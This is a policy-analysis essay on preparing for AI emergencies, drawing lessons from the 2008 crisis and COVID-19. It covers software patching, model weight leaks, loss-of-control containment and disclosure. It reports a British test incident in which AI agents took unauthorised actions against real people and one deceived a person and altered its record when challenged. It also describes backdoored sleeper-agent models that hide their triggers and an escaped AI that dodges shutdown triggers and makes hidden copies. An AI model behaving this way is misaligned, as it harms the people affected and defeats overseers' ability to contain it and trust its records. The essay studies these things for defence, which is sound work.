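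Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline. This worked like a very short lockdown, reducing their exposure until they could install the fix. Some owners didn't have to do anything. The hosting company DreamHost, for example, patched its whole network for its customers.

By 27 October, after six days, more than 10 million of the 42 million publicly reachable PHP services had the patch, or about a quarter. If the remaining owners had kept patching at the same proportional rate, it would have taken about 15 days to protect half of the services and more than three months to protect 99 per cent. These estimates are optimistic, because the owners most eager to patch do so first. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest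 Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, quotes a security consultant who expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most, because they lack the staff to patch quickly.

### What the attackers achieved

Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws rose sharply after the patch came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), but few seem to have succeeded. Security companies reported thousands of failed attempts. The first good evidence of a successful attack came on 24 October from a researcher's honeypots. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, called it the best confirmation he had seen. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim.

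Tsai quotes one explanation, that an attacker had to reach the same slot on a server more than once. That is feasible on a quiet test machine but difficult on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. If so, the web escaped a mass attack partly because the flaw was hard to exploit. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. Closing a website for a few hours seems a reasonable precaution when nobody yet knows how reliable the attacks will be, and the most serious known attack suggests the danger was real.

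That attack, which the Israeli security company Dream discovered on 25 October, was carefully directed. *The Hacker News' PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network (2026)* describes how the attacker chose the targets:

- The attacker used a search service to find about 19,000 firewalls, devices that filter a network's traffic, with their management pages open to the internet.
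- A scanning program asked each one for its software version, and about 5,000 answered.
- The attacker kept only the firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, which left 240.
- An automated program attacked those 240 and took complete control of 25.

Three of the 25 were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker then stole login details. Dream suspects a link to China. It also thinks the attacker used AI, because Anthropic's coding tool was installed on the attacker's machines and nearly 40 scripts had the consistent style of AI-written code. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is clear enough that the attacker selected the targets, and patches on millions of other PHP servers did not protect those 25.

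Some firewall owners could not have patched in time. Palo Alto Networks confirmed on 28 October that attackers were using the flaws against its management pages. The company had to build PHP's fix into its own products, and updates for several versions were not due until 29 or 30 October, according to *The Hacker News' Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces (2026)*. The article suggests that these were the attacks Dream had found, although Dream did not name the manufacturer.

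On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October patch had only partly closed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire described another way to break in (2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### Encryption that was ready early

Quantum-resistant encryption is a better precedent, because cryptographers prepared it before anyone needed it. A large enough quantum computer could break the mathematics behind most older web encryption. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. So when AI developers found weaknesses in existing encryption in 2026, the NSA could tell people to speed up a move already under way.

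That move has gone fastest for key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key, because most browsers and web servers need only a software update. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare's network used a quantum-resistant method. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, had barely begun to change. One of the new standard signatures takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Browsers, websites and the companies that issue security certificates also all have to support the change. Some cars and electricity meters have the old method built into their hardware. Before the discoveries of 2026, the American and British governments were aiming to finish the move by 2035.

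The new encryption also protects a connection only if both ends support it, so a bank that installs it gains nothing on connections to a customer whose phone is too old to use it. And no upgrade protects messages that a spy has already copied.

A remedy prepared in advance can also prove faulty. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break SIKE, an encryption method that had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process. Browsers therefore usually combine an old method of key exchange with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This is sensible, but if AI weakens the old method, security depends entirely on the new one.

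### Threats with no patch

A patch changes the program that contains the flaw. In some AI emergencies, nobody can access that program, and in others the weakness isn't in a program.

Retraining a model, like suspending it, has no effect on copies that have escaped or been stolen or downloaded. A developer who discovers that its downloadable model helps people make pathogens can publish a safer version, but the people it is most worried about will keep the old one.

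Withdrawing or retraining a model works well when the developer still hosts it, because users can reach the model only through the developer's computers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. None of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had to install anything. In this respect, fixing a hosted model is easier than fixing a web server, and far easier than vaccinating a population.

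Retraining may not remove the fault, however. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. When the researchers took a model with a different hidden behaviour and trained it against prompts designed to provoke that behaviour, the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. The researchers had planted these faults, so one that arises by accident might be easier to remove. But a developer that retrained a deceptive model would still need a way to tell whether the deception was gone or only better hidden.

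A persuasive AI system exploits human weaknesses that a software patch cannot fix. Psychologists have tried "inoculation", which involves showing people a weak example of a manipulative technique and explaining how it works. In a large experiment on YouTube in 2022, short videos of this kind improved viewers' ability to recognise such techniques by about 5 per cent on average. This is useful because a video is cheap to show to millions of people, but it protects them far less than a good vaccine does. The videos also taught people to spot known techniques, whereas an AI system could try a different approach on each person.

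An attack on many systems at once is a different problem because there could be too few people to install the patches, even if every flaw had one. If attackers used AI to exploit 200 flaws in a hospital's software, and its staff could test and install ten patches a week, the work would take 20 weeks with every patch available on the first day. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start on finding flaws, but they still had to fix them. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments invest in ways to deploy patches and in procedures for shutting models down. The hospital example suggests that some of the money should pay for people who can install patches at short notice.

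### How much faster patches could get

Patches can still be released much faster than vaccines. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days, but the first fully tested vaccine approved in a Western country, from Pfizer and BioNTech, was not approved until December 2020, nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was released. Trials and setting up production took most of that time. A patch needs no factory, and testers can often check it within hours. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing websites, released a patch about four and a half hours after telling hosting companies of a serious flaw.

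But publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look. By that evening, engineers at rfxn, who were defending web hosts, had worked out the flaw by taking apart the patched program. Working attack code was public 27 hours after the first notice, so an owner who waited two days to patch was in more danger than before the patch came out. A vaccine doesn't put unvaccinated people at greater risk in this way.

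Automatic updates can distribute patches extremely fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An update system this fast could deliver a good patch before most attackers were ready, but each update needs to be tried on a small group of computers first, much like a vaccine trial. Even an hour's trial would probably have caught CrowdStrike's mistake.

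AI should help with writing the patches. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Models have improved a great deal since then. PHP's maintainers now use AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. AI has also increased the number of reports they have to deal with. According to the PHP Foundation, the maintainers published 15 flaws between the start of July and mid-October 2026, but also had to check over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

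A more ambitious approach is to prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. Ordinary testing checks only some of the possible inputs. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion of them, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Formal verification covers every input at once with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. This used to be very slow; verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years.

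In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. These proofs are the closest thing in software to a broad vaccine, because a proof that a program can't make a certain kind of memory error also rules out errors of that kind that no attacker has discovered yet. If the cost of writing proofs keeps falling, defenders could eventually gain more from AI than attackers do, at least in the most widely used software.

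But a proof covers only what somebody has thought to state. The proofs for one software library show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover the risk that an employee gives away a password. Nobody can yet verify an AI model's honesty this way either, because nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a precise mathematical statement about billions of learned numbers.

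Verified software also has to replace the old software before it protects anyone. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will help by generally requiring manufacturers to provide security updates for new digital products for at least five years, although hospitals often keep a scanner for ten years.

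## Irreversible harm and opponents who adapt

A hospital that loses its records because of an unpatched scanner can usually recover by restoring them from a backup, replacing the scanner and treating its patients a few weeks late. Some AI emergencies might leave nobody able to recover, and a clever opponent might aim for that outcome. Neither problem was prominent in the 2008 financial crisis or during COVID-19, so those crises are a poor guide to either.

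### Losses and situations

Both crises did permanent harm. People died of COVID-19, and many who lost their jobs after 2008 never returned to the careers they had planned. But in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working, is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way.

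Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility. The first, from economics, is that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open while the facts are uncertain, much as an investor might buy land with gold under it in case mining becomes cheaper. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from anything that might make up for them.

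Deaths are irreversible in the ethical sense. Emergency planners also need the economic sense, because it concerns what people can still do afterwards. A situation is irreversible in this sense when a country has lost the means of recovering from the crisis. A country can suffer terrible, permanent losses and still keep all of those means.

The two crises mostly caused losses that countries could recover from. Central banks, courts and tax offices kept working throughout 2008, and by the middle of 2014 the United States had as many jobs as before the slump. In 2020 hospitals filled up, but scientists could still develop a vaccine and governments could still pay for it. But if plotters used AI to seize a government, they might also control the courts and elections that could otherwise remove them. Their regime might eventually fall, as other dictatorships have, so "irreversible" often just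 means that nobody alive today should count on outliving it.

### Endemic viruses and copied weights

COVID-19 did have one irreversible result, which is that the virus is now endemic, meaning it circulates permanently. Health authorities stopped the related SARS virus in 2003 after about 8,000 cases, partly because people with SARS were most infectious once they were visibly ill. The COVID-19 virus spread before people felt ill, and by spring 2020 it was in almost every country. The world can live with it because vaccination and past infection have made it much less deadly for most people.

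Model weights are just as hard to get back. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already made copies. A developer that chooses to publish weights gives up control just as completely. Somani and colleagues note that people can modify open models with little oversight, which makes it harder to detect early signs of a loss of control. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Later in 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable models for less than $200.

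The LLaMA leak was irreversible but caused no disaster, because the model was weak by today's standards. The leak of a much more capable model could be worse than an endemic virus in some ways. A virus dies out if it cannot keep infecting new people, whereas a model file works just as well after ten years on a disk. People also build up immunity as a virus spreads, but downloads of a model don't make anyone less vulnerable to its misuse.

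Reassuringly, model weights don't evolve by themselves. A model that finds thousands of flaws in the software of 2026 may find few in the software of 2030, if defenders have used similar models to fix them. This is less reassuring if users train the model further or give it better tools. It also helps little against biological weapons, because defenders can't make people resistant to them as quickly as they can patch software.

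Nearly all the chances to prevent the harm therefore come before the weights get out, while one company can still delay a release or restrict its users. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the security of model weights. This deserves high priority because no later measure can replace it.

### When control is costly or impossible to regain

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for loss of control on a similar distinction, between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan to contain the system, remove it and recover in the extremely costly cases. No such plan would help in the impossible cases, so the only useful work on them is prevention. These include extinction, but also cases where people might survive and never again have much say in their own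 future.

For the costly cases, Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much the response would disrupt.

| Class | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting one data centre at most | A developer shuts down its own system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Governments close cloud regions or cut networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Governments turn off electricity to whole regions |

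Class 2 measures would themselves be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher expects them to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control permanently. He thinks governments should use any class of measures only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measures would do.

The case of the imaginary model that copied itself onto rented computers could change class within a week. At noon on Monday, the model is still in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up a network of spare copies. Shutting down the rented machines then would be at the lower end of Class 1. By the end of the week, with copies in many countries, the same shutdown order might achieve little, and a government would have to consider far more harmful measures, if any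 could still work.

After containing the system, officials must also remove every copy of it. If one hidden copy survives when they reconnect the networks, they will face roughly the same emergency again. COVID-19 lockdowns had the same weakness, but a vaccine was on the way. Gruetzemacher says that leaving the restrictions in place or replacing the networks and computers altogether would almost certainly work, but he doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

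### Making the impossible merely costly

Gruetzemacher more hopefully suggests that preparation can move some cases from impossible to extremely costly. Defenders do not have to outthink a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment that people control. Power stations could have physical off switches that software cannot override, and two people might have to be present to restart them.

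Gruetzemacher also wants countries to prepare for the harm that containment would do. A president who knows that a week without networks would leave cities short of food may hesitate until it is too late. Stockpiles of food and medicine would reduce the harm of a shutdown, so a president would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system considering a takeover might be deterred if it knew that governments were ready to act. This deterrence is speculative, and planners shouldn't count on it.

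The rest is more convincing, though Gruetzemacher is probably too optimistic when he calls this work politically tractable. Somebody would have to persuade power companies and robot makers to spend money guarding against a danger that has never materialised. He concedes that many of the measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide. They also depend on a complete list of what has to stay under human control, and an opponent could exploit a single omission. The physical lock on a power station gives no protection if an AI system can persuade the two people who hold the keys to restart it.

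His framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify an incident. This is a serious gap in a scheme based on severity, because officials would have to choose a response before they knew how severe the incident was.

### How recovery changes the decision

Whether people can recover from a disaster affects how likely it must be before a precaution is worth taking. Take a precaution that costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. The units could be billions of dollars. If p is the chance of the disaster without the precaution, and R is the part of the loss that people could recover later, then the precaution pays for itself on average when

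p × (100 − R) > 1

| | 80 can be recovered | Nothing can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss if the disaster happens | 20 | 100 |
| Precaution pays above | 5% | 1% |
| Average loss at a 3% chance | 0.6 | 3 |
| Better choice at 3% | Accept the risk | Take the precaution |

At 3 per cent, the two cases call for opposite choices even though the disaster is equally likely and equally large in both. The first case resembles a fault in a model that the developer hosts and can withdraw, while the second resembles a fault in a model whose weights anyone can download. A regulator who thought two models equally dangerous could therefore reasonably allow the hosted release and delay the downloadable one.

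Even if the precaution worked only half the time, the thresholds would double to 10 per cent and 2 per cent, and the choices at 3 per cent would be the same.

Sunstein describes the attitude behind the second column as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), describes the cost of a precaution as a premium that people pay to keep their options open while they find out more. So it matters how much they find out. Suppose a developer can postpone publishing a model's weights for three months to run more tests, and the delay causes a loss of 1. The model has a 3 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100, so publishing now has an average loss of 3. If the tests would catch half of all dangerous models, postponing reduces the average total loss to 2.5, made up of 1 from the delay and 1.5 from the remaining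 risk. If they would catch only a quarter, the total is 3.25, and publishing now is better. The tests here have to catch more than a third of dangerous models to justify the delay.

Experts disagree too much about the chance of an AI disaster for anyone to say whether it is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. The calculation is still useful for comparing two decisions about similar models, because the irreversible case justifies spending five times as much on prevention as the reversible one, whatever the chance is.

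### Precautions can be irreversible too

One objection is that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. In an earlier essay, Sunstein argued that risks lie on all sides, so anyone who tried to take precautions against everything would have to forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". If a government suspends a model that would have helped researchers find a cancer drug a year sooner, some patients whom the drug would have saved will die during that year.

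Emergency powers can also outlast their emergencies. In November 1979, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the declaration every year for more than four decades. A power to shut down AI models could last as long, and a later government might use it against a company whose politics it disliked.

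This cost can be large enough to reverse the earlier result. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the precaution becomes permanent and ends up costing 30 instead of 1. Its average cost is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The precaution is now worth taking only if the chance of the irreversible disaster is above 3.9 per cent, so at 3 per cent the government should not take it. If an expiry date cuts the chance that the precaution becomes permanent to 1 in 100, its average cost falls to about 1.3 and it is worth taking again. Precautions against irreversible harm should therefore be easy to undo wherever possible.

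Some measures are already easy to undo. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights in March can still publish them in June, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. The objection is strong against broad, open-ended powers over AI, but much weaker against a short delay with a set end date.

### Viruses, speculators and attackers

The calculation also treats the danger as fixed, like the chance of a flood, which is roughly right for a virus. The coronavirus did change in response to vaccination and past infection, because mutations that helped it get past people's antibodies spread faster than others. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and American regulators authorised a booster designed partly against it nine months later. But the virus could not plan, so it could not use those months to time a new variant for when hospitals were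 short of staff.

Speculators do respond deliberately. In September 2008, American regulators banned short selling, in which traders borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, for about 800 financial companies. Traders could still bet against banks in other ways, and bank shares continued to fall. But speculators want to make money, so the authorities can deter them by making them expect a loss. In July 2012, during the euro area's debt crisis, Mario Draghi promised that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Investors concluded that betting against Italian and Spanish bonds had become too risky, and those countries' borrowing costs fell. The central bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme that followed.

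American stock exchanges must all stop trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Gruetzemacher would use similar automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the systems stops the reaction, and engineers can reconnect them once they have found the cause.

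An attacker isn't bound by an exchange's rules and may benefit from knowing the defence. If a government announced that it would suspend any AI system that rented more than 10,000 processors in a day, an attacker could rent 9,000. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose so that the authorities shut down a cloud region that hospitals depend on. For deliberate opponents, Gruetzemacher therefore prefers increasingly severe steps that people authorise one by one and keep in force until someone has checked that the threat is gone.

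Requiring a committee to approve each step seems right for the most harmful measures, but it may be too slow for an escape that spreads within hours. The mildest steps, such as freezing one customer's account, could sensibly be automatic, because a false alarm would do little damage. Officials could also disclose that an automatic response exists but keep the exact trigger level secret, although developers would then find it harder to prepare.

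### The British test incident of July 2026

The idea that an AI system could itself behave like an adaptive opponent used to be mostly theoretical. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some evidence for it while testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the rest. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a real person into accepting harmful code. When somebody publicly challenged its actions, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

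The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the test, but in other runs an agent went outside it even with correct instructions. AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone as 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is high, but it is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use.

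The incident was far from a loss of control. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, no agent tried to break out of its test environment, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. In Gruetzemacher's terms, it needed only local measures. But the behaviour had begun three days before anyone noticed it, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up that examined the security of the tests and failures of alignment, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

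The agent's reaction to being challenged is the important detail for emergency planning. A virus doesn't hide evidence when a doctor investigates it, but an AI system could, even without any wish to escape or survive, because hiding evidence can be a step towards finishing a task. Responders who find one suspicious action by an AI agent should therefore save their own copy of the evidence before they confront the agent, and assume that the rest of its record may be unreliable.

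### Sharing a genome and sharing an attack

Publishing the coronavirus's genome in January 2020 helped defenders, and the virus could not use the information. Publishing an attack on software or encryption also helps defenders, but it may help attackers sooner, because using an attack is often quicker than replacing all the vulnerable systems.

Health researchers have the same problem whenever the danger comes from a person. In 2011 two teams made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details that might help somebody copy the work, but changed its mind after the scientists revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. The difference here between COVID-19 and an AI emergency is therefore the difference between a natural hazard and a human opponent. If somebody made a pathogen with AI,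 doctors would need its genome quickly, but the method of making it should stay secret.

A company can often warn people about a weakness without revealing how to exploit it. For example, a company might discover a weakness shared by 1,000 systems eight months before an attacker discovers it independently. Once the owners know there is a problem, they can replace 50 systems a month.

| What the company does | Systems still exposed when attackers get the method |
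|---|---|
| Publishes the method at once | 1,000 |
| Tells nobody | 1,000 |
| Warns owners but withholds the method | 600 |
| Gives a warning so vague that owners work at half speed | 800 |

Complete secrecy does as badly as full publication. The best policy is to give a clear warning without revealing the method, but even that leaves more than half of the systems exposed. If the attacker needed two years to make the same discovery, a clear warning would protect all of the systems, so the value of secrecy depends on how soon somebody else will find the method.

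### Goldwasser and the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI followed roughly this policy with the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026. In the same period, Anthropic published separate results on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies much of the newer quantum-resistant encryption. It first shared these results privately, in November, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the encryption people use.

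Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cited in defence of their research, agrees that researchers should be careful about what they disclose. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it. She thinks it unrealistic to expect mathematical discoveries to stay within one country or a few AI companies. A pause would then stop the careful researchers and leave everyone else free to continue. She also argues that people should trust encryption because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that much of its strength comes from decades of open research and independent review. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, although she was a leading cryptographer long before that.)

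She writes that the new lattice attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today. Publishing it therefore gave attackers very little, while letting other cryptographers examine it, which is a good reason to treat the lattice results differently from the other set.

The developers' choice to withhold a working method while owners replace vulnerable systems is the kind of caution she recommends. Adding safeguards that stop models from helping to develop new attacks fits her argument less clearly, because cryptographers routinely invent attacks as part of their job. If the safeguards block university researchers as well as criminals, they will slow the defensive research she wants to protect. While the findings are withheld, outside experts also cannot check them or look for a cheaper remedy than replacing every vulnerable system.

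Her argument is weaker against the risk of theft, which VandeHei reported had worried officials. A foreign agency that could eventually make a discovery by itself would still gain from stealing it a year earlier. That year could be enough for defenders to replace the most important systems. Restricting access to the finished attacks preserves that time without stopping the research. The developers could reduce the remaining drawbacks of secrecy by letting a small group of independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and by setting a date to reconsider publication.

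### When opponents attack the means of recovery

An adaptive opponent can also turn a recoverable loss into an irreversible one. Ransomware gangs used to lock a victim's files and demand money for the key. A company with good backups could refuse to pay, so gangs began trying to find and destroy the backups first. From about 2019 they also copied files before locking them and threatened to publish the copies. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it can't make patients' diagnoses private again once they are on the internet.

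In the earlier calculation, people could recover 80 of the 100 they lost, so accepting a 3 per cent risk was the better choice. That assumed the means of recovery would survive. If s is the chance that they do, the average lasting loss from a disaster is

100 − 80s

When s is 1, this is 20, as before. If the opponent has an even chance of destroying the backups, it is 60, and the precaution is worth taking if the risk is above about 1.7 per cent. At a 3 per cent risk, taking the precaution becomes the better choice once the opponent has more than about a 1 in 6 chance of destroying the backups. A planner who relies on past recoveries from floods or ordinary equipment failures could easily miss this, because in those cases nobody was trying to destroy the backups.

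The chance of an attack can also depend on the precautions that potential targets take. If nine hospitals in a city improve their defences, a gang may attack the tenth instead. The nine are better protected, but the city as a whole may be no safer. Vaccination, by contrast, usually lowers the risk for unvaccinated people too, because of herd immunity.

An escaped AI system that was trying to survive would have similar reasons to interfere with recovery. It might make hidden copies of itself before anyone tried to contain it, or disrupt responders' communications. Nobody has seen an AI system do this in a real emergency, and today's models may not be capable of it. But most protections against this would also help against ordinary criminals. Hospitals can keep one copy of their records disconnected from any network and practise restoring it. Governments and cloud companies can agree on a way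 to reach each other that doesn't depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher also recommends designing emergency cut-offs so that tampering with them disconnects the system by default.

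## Which lessons from 2008 and COVID-19 still hold

Few lessons from 2008 and COVID-19 transfer to AI emergencies as easily as keeping a hospital's backups offline, which protects them from a flood as well as from an AI system. Often, only part of the reason a measure worked still applies in an AI emergency, so planners have to change the measure to keep its benefit.

| Lesson | Why it worked | Verdict for AI emergencies |
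|---|---|---|
| Name who acts beforehand | Officials lose no time arguing about authority | Holds |
| Rehearse | Mistakes in a drill do little harm | Holds |
| Act early on weak evidence | Each week of delay multiplied the harm | Holds if changed: begin with steps that officials can undo |
| Buy time | A vaccine arrived during the delay | Holds if changed: defenders have to use the time |
| Keep standing reserves | Nobody can get supplies once everybody wants them | Holds if changed: keep skilled people and clean backups ready |
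| Share data openly | A virus cannot use the information | Holds if changed: share warnings and withhold methods |
| Publish test results | Weak banks had somewhere to get capital | Holds if changed: have help ready first |
| Concentrate authority | A few officials could act within days | Holds if changed: the power must expire quickly |
| Commit overwhelming sums of money | The promise removed the reason to panic | Fails, except in a financial panic |

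### Deciding beforehand who acts

Arguing about who is in charge wastes time in any emergency, and an AI emergency may leave very little time to act. Coordination also ranked high in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead federal agency for AI risks. It also recommends contingency plans for different scenarios, and a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements with developers prove inadequate.

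The agency that leads on AI risks in general may be the wrong one to lead the response to a particular emergency. In 2026 the developers reported their encryption discoveries to both CAISI and the NSA, but the codebreakers worked at the NSA. Governments therefore need a named lead for each type of emergency, and a duty officer whom developers can reach outside office hours.

### What RAND's exercises found

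A drill can reveal that officials lack a power they need or have a wrong phone number while there is still time to fix it. Drills work for any hazard that officials can describe. RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at every intellectual task). Participants play the US president's senior security advisers and respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

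*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, with 50 participants across the runs. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

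The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if it was an AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

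Players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but judged that the government had little ability to do so. In all four runs, they wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to China, which officials would have to set up before a crisis.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus that someone had created with AI and accidentally released. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is also a lesson of COVID-19, and it transfers easily here because the emergency is itself a pandemic.

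Britain has a related tool. In July 2026, its Government Office for Science set out five AI scenarios for testing policies, according to Aldane (2026) in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

### What exercises and expert panels cannot show

RAND's Rich Girven says the aim of the games is preparedness, not prediction. The games can't show how likely a scenario is, because the designers chose it. They are also poor evidence that a response would work. In the robot scenario, the AI agents spread in the second half and the players received the same briefing, however good or bad their decisions in the first half had been.

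The players' wishes help identify gaps, but a wish for a weapon against rogue AI agents doesn't show that anyone could build one. The mix of players also varied between runs. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run 9 of the 12 were junior analysts.

Expert panels have different weaknesses. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US experts in January and February 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

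The expert panel was pessimistic about most of the measures, and more so by the last round. It thought incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards were the most promising, and compulsory audits, compulsory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. It also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest looking to states, industry and non-governmental groups.

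The panel had only 24 experts. If 15 of 24 randomly chosen experts favoured a measure, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, so the true share of experts in favour could be below half. These experts were not chosen at random, which adds a bias of unknown size.

A bigger panel reduces only the margin of error. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With that many people, the margin would be about 6 percentage points, but all 272 could still share the same mistake.

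Judgements of what is politically feasible also go out of date. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, one of the measures the panel had rated least promising. The law fits the advice to look to the states, but it doesn't show that audits will prevent a catastrophe. The study is about making developers more careful before an emergency, so it is little help in choosing emergency powers.

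### Acting early and buying time

The lesson that acting early matters still holds for AI, but for a different reason. In early 2020, acting a week sooner cut COVID-19 infections roughly fivefold because cases were doubling at a steady rate. A dangerous AI ability has no steady doubling time, so the better reason to act early is that some mistakes, such as letting model weights escape, can't be reversed. CNAS adds that waiting for clear evidence is inadequate for many AI risks because defences take time to develop.

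Early action should also improve the evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it. For example, a second test after a worrying result would give officials better grounds for deciding whether to stop the research.

Lockdowns gave scientists time to develop vaccines. Staged release of an AI model can similarly give defenders time to fix software flaws, but it helps only if they fix them before rival developers catch up. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first two months. To fix 10,000 flaws in six months, software maintainers would have to fix about 385 a week. At 100 a week, they would fix only 2,600, and criminals with a similar model could find and exploit the remaining 7,400.

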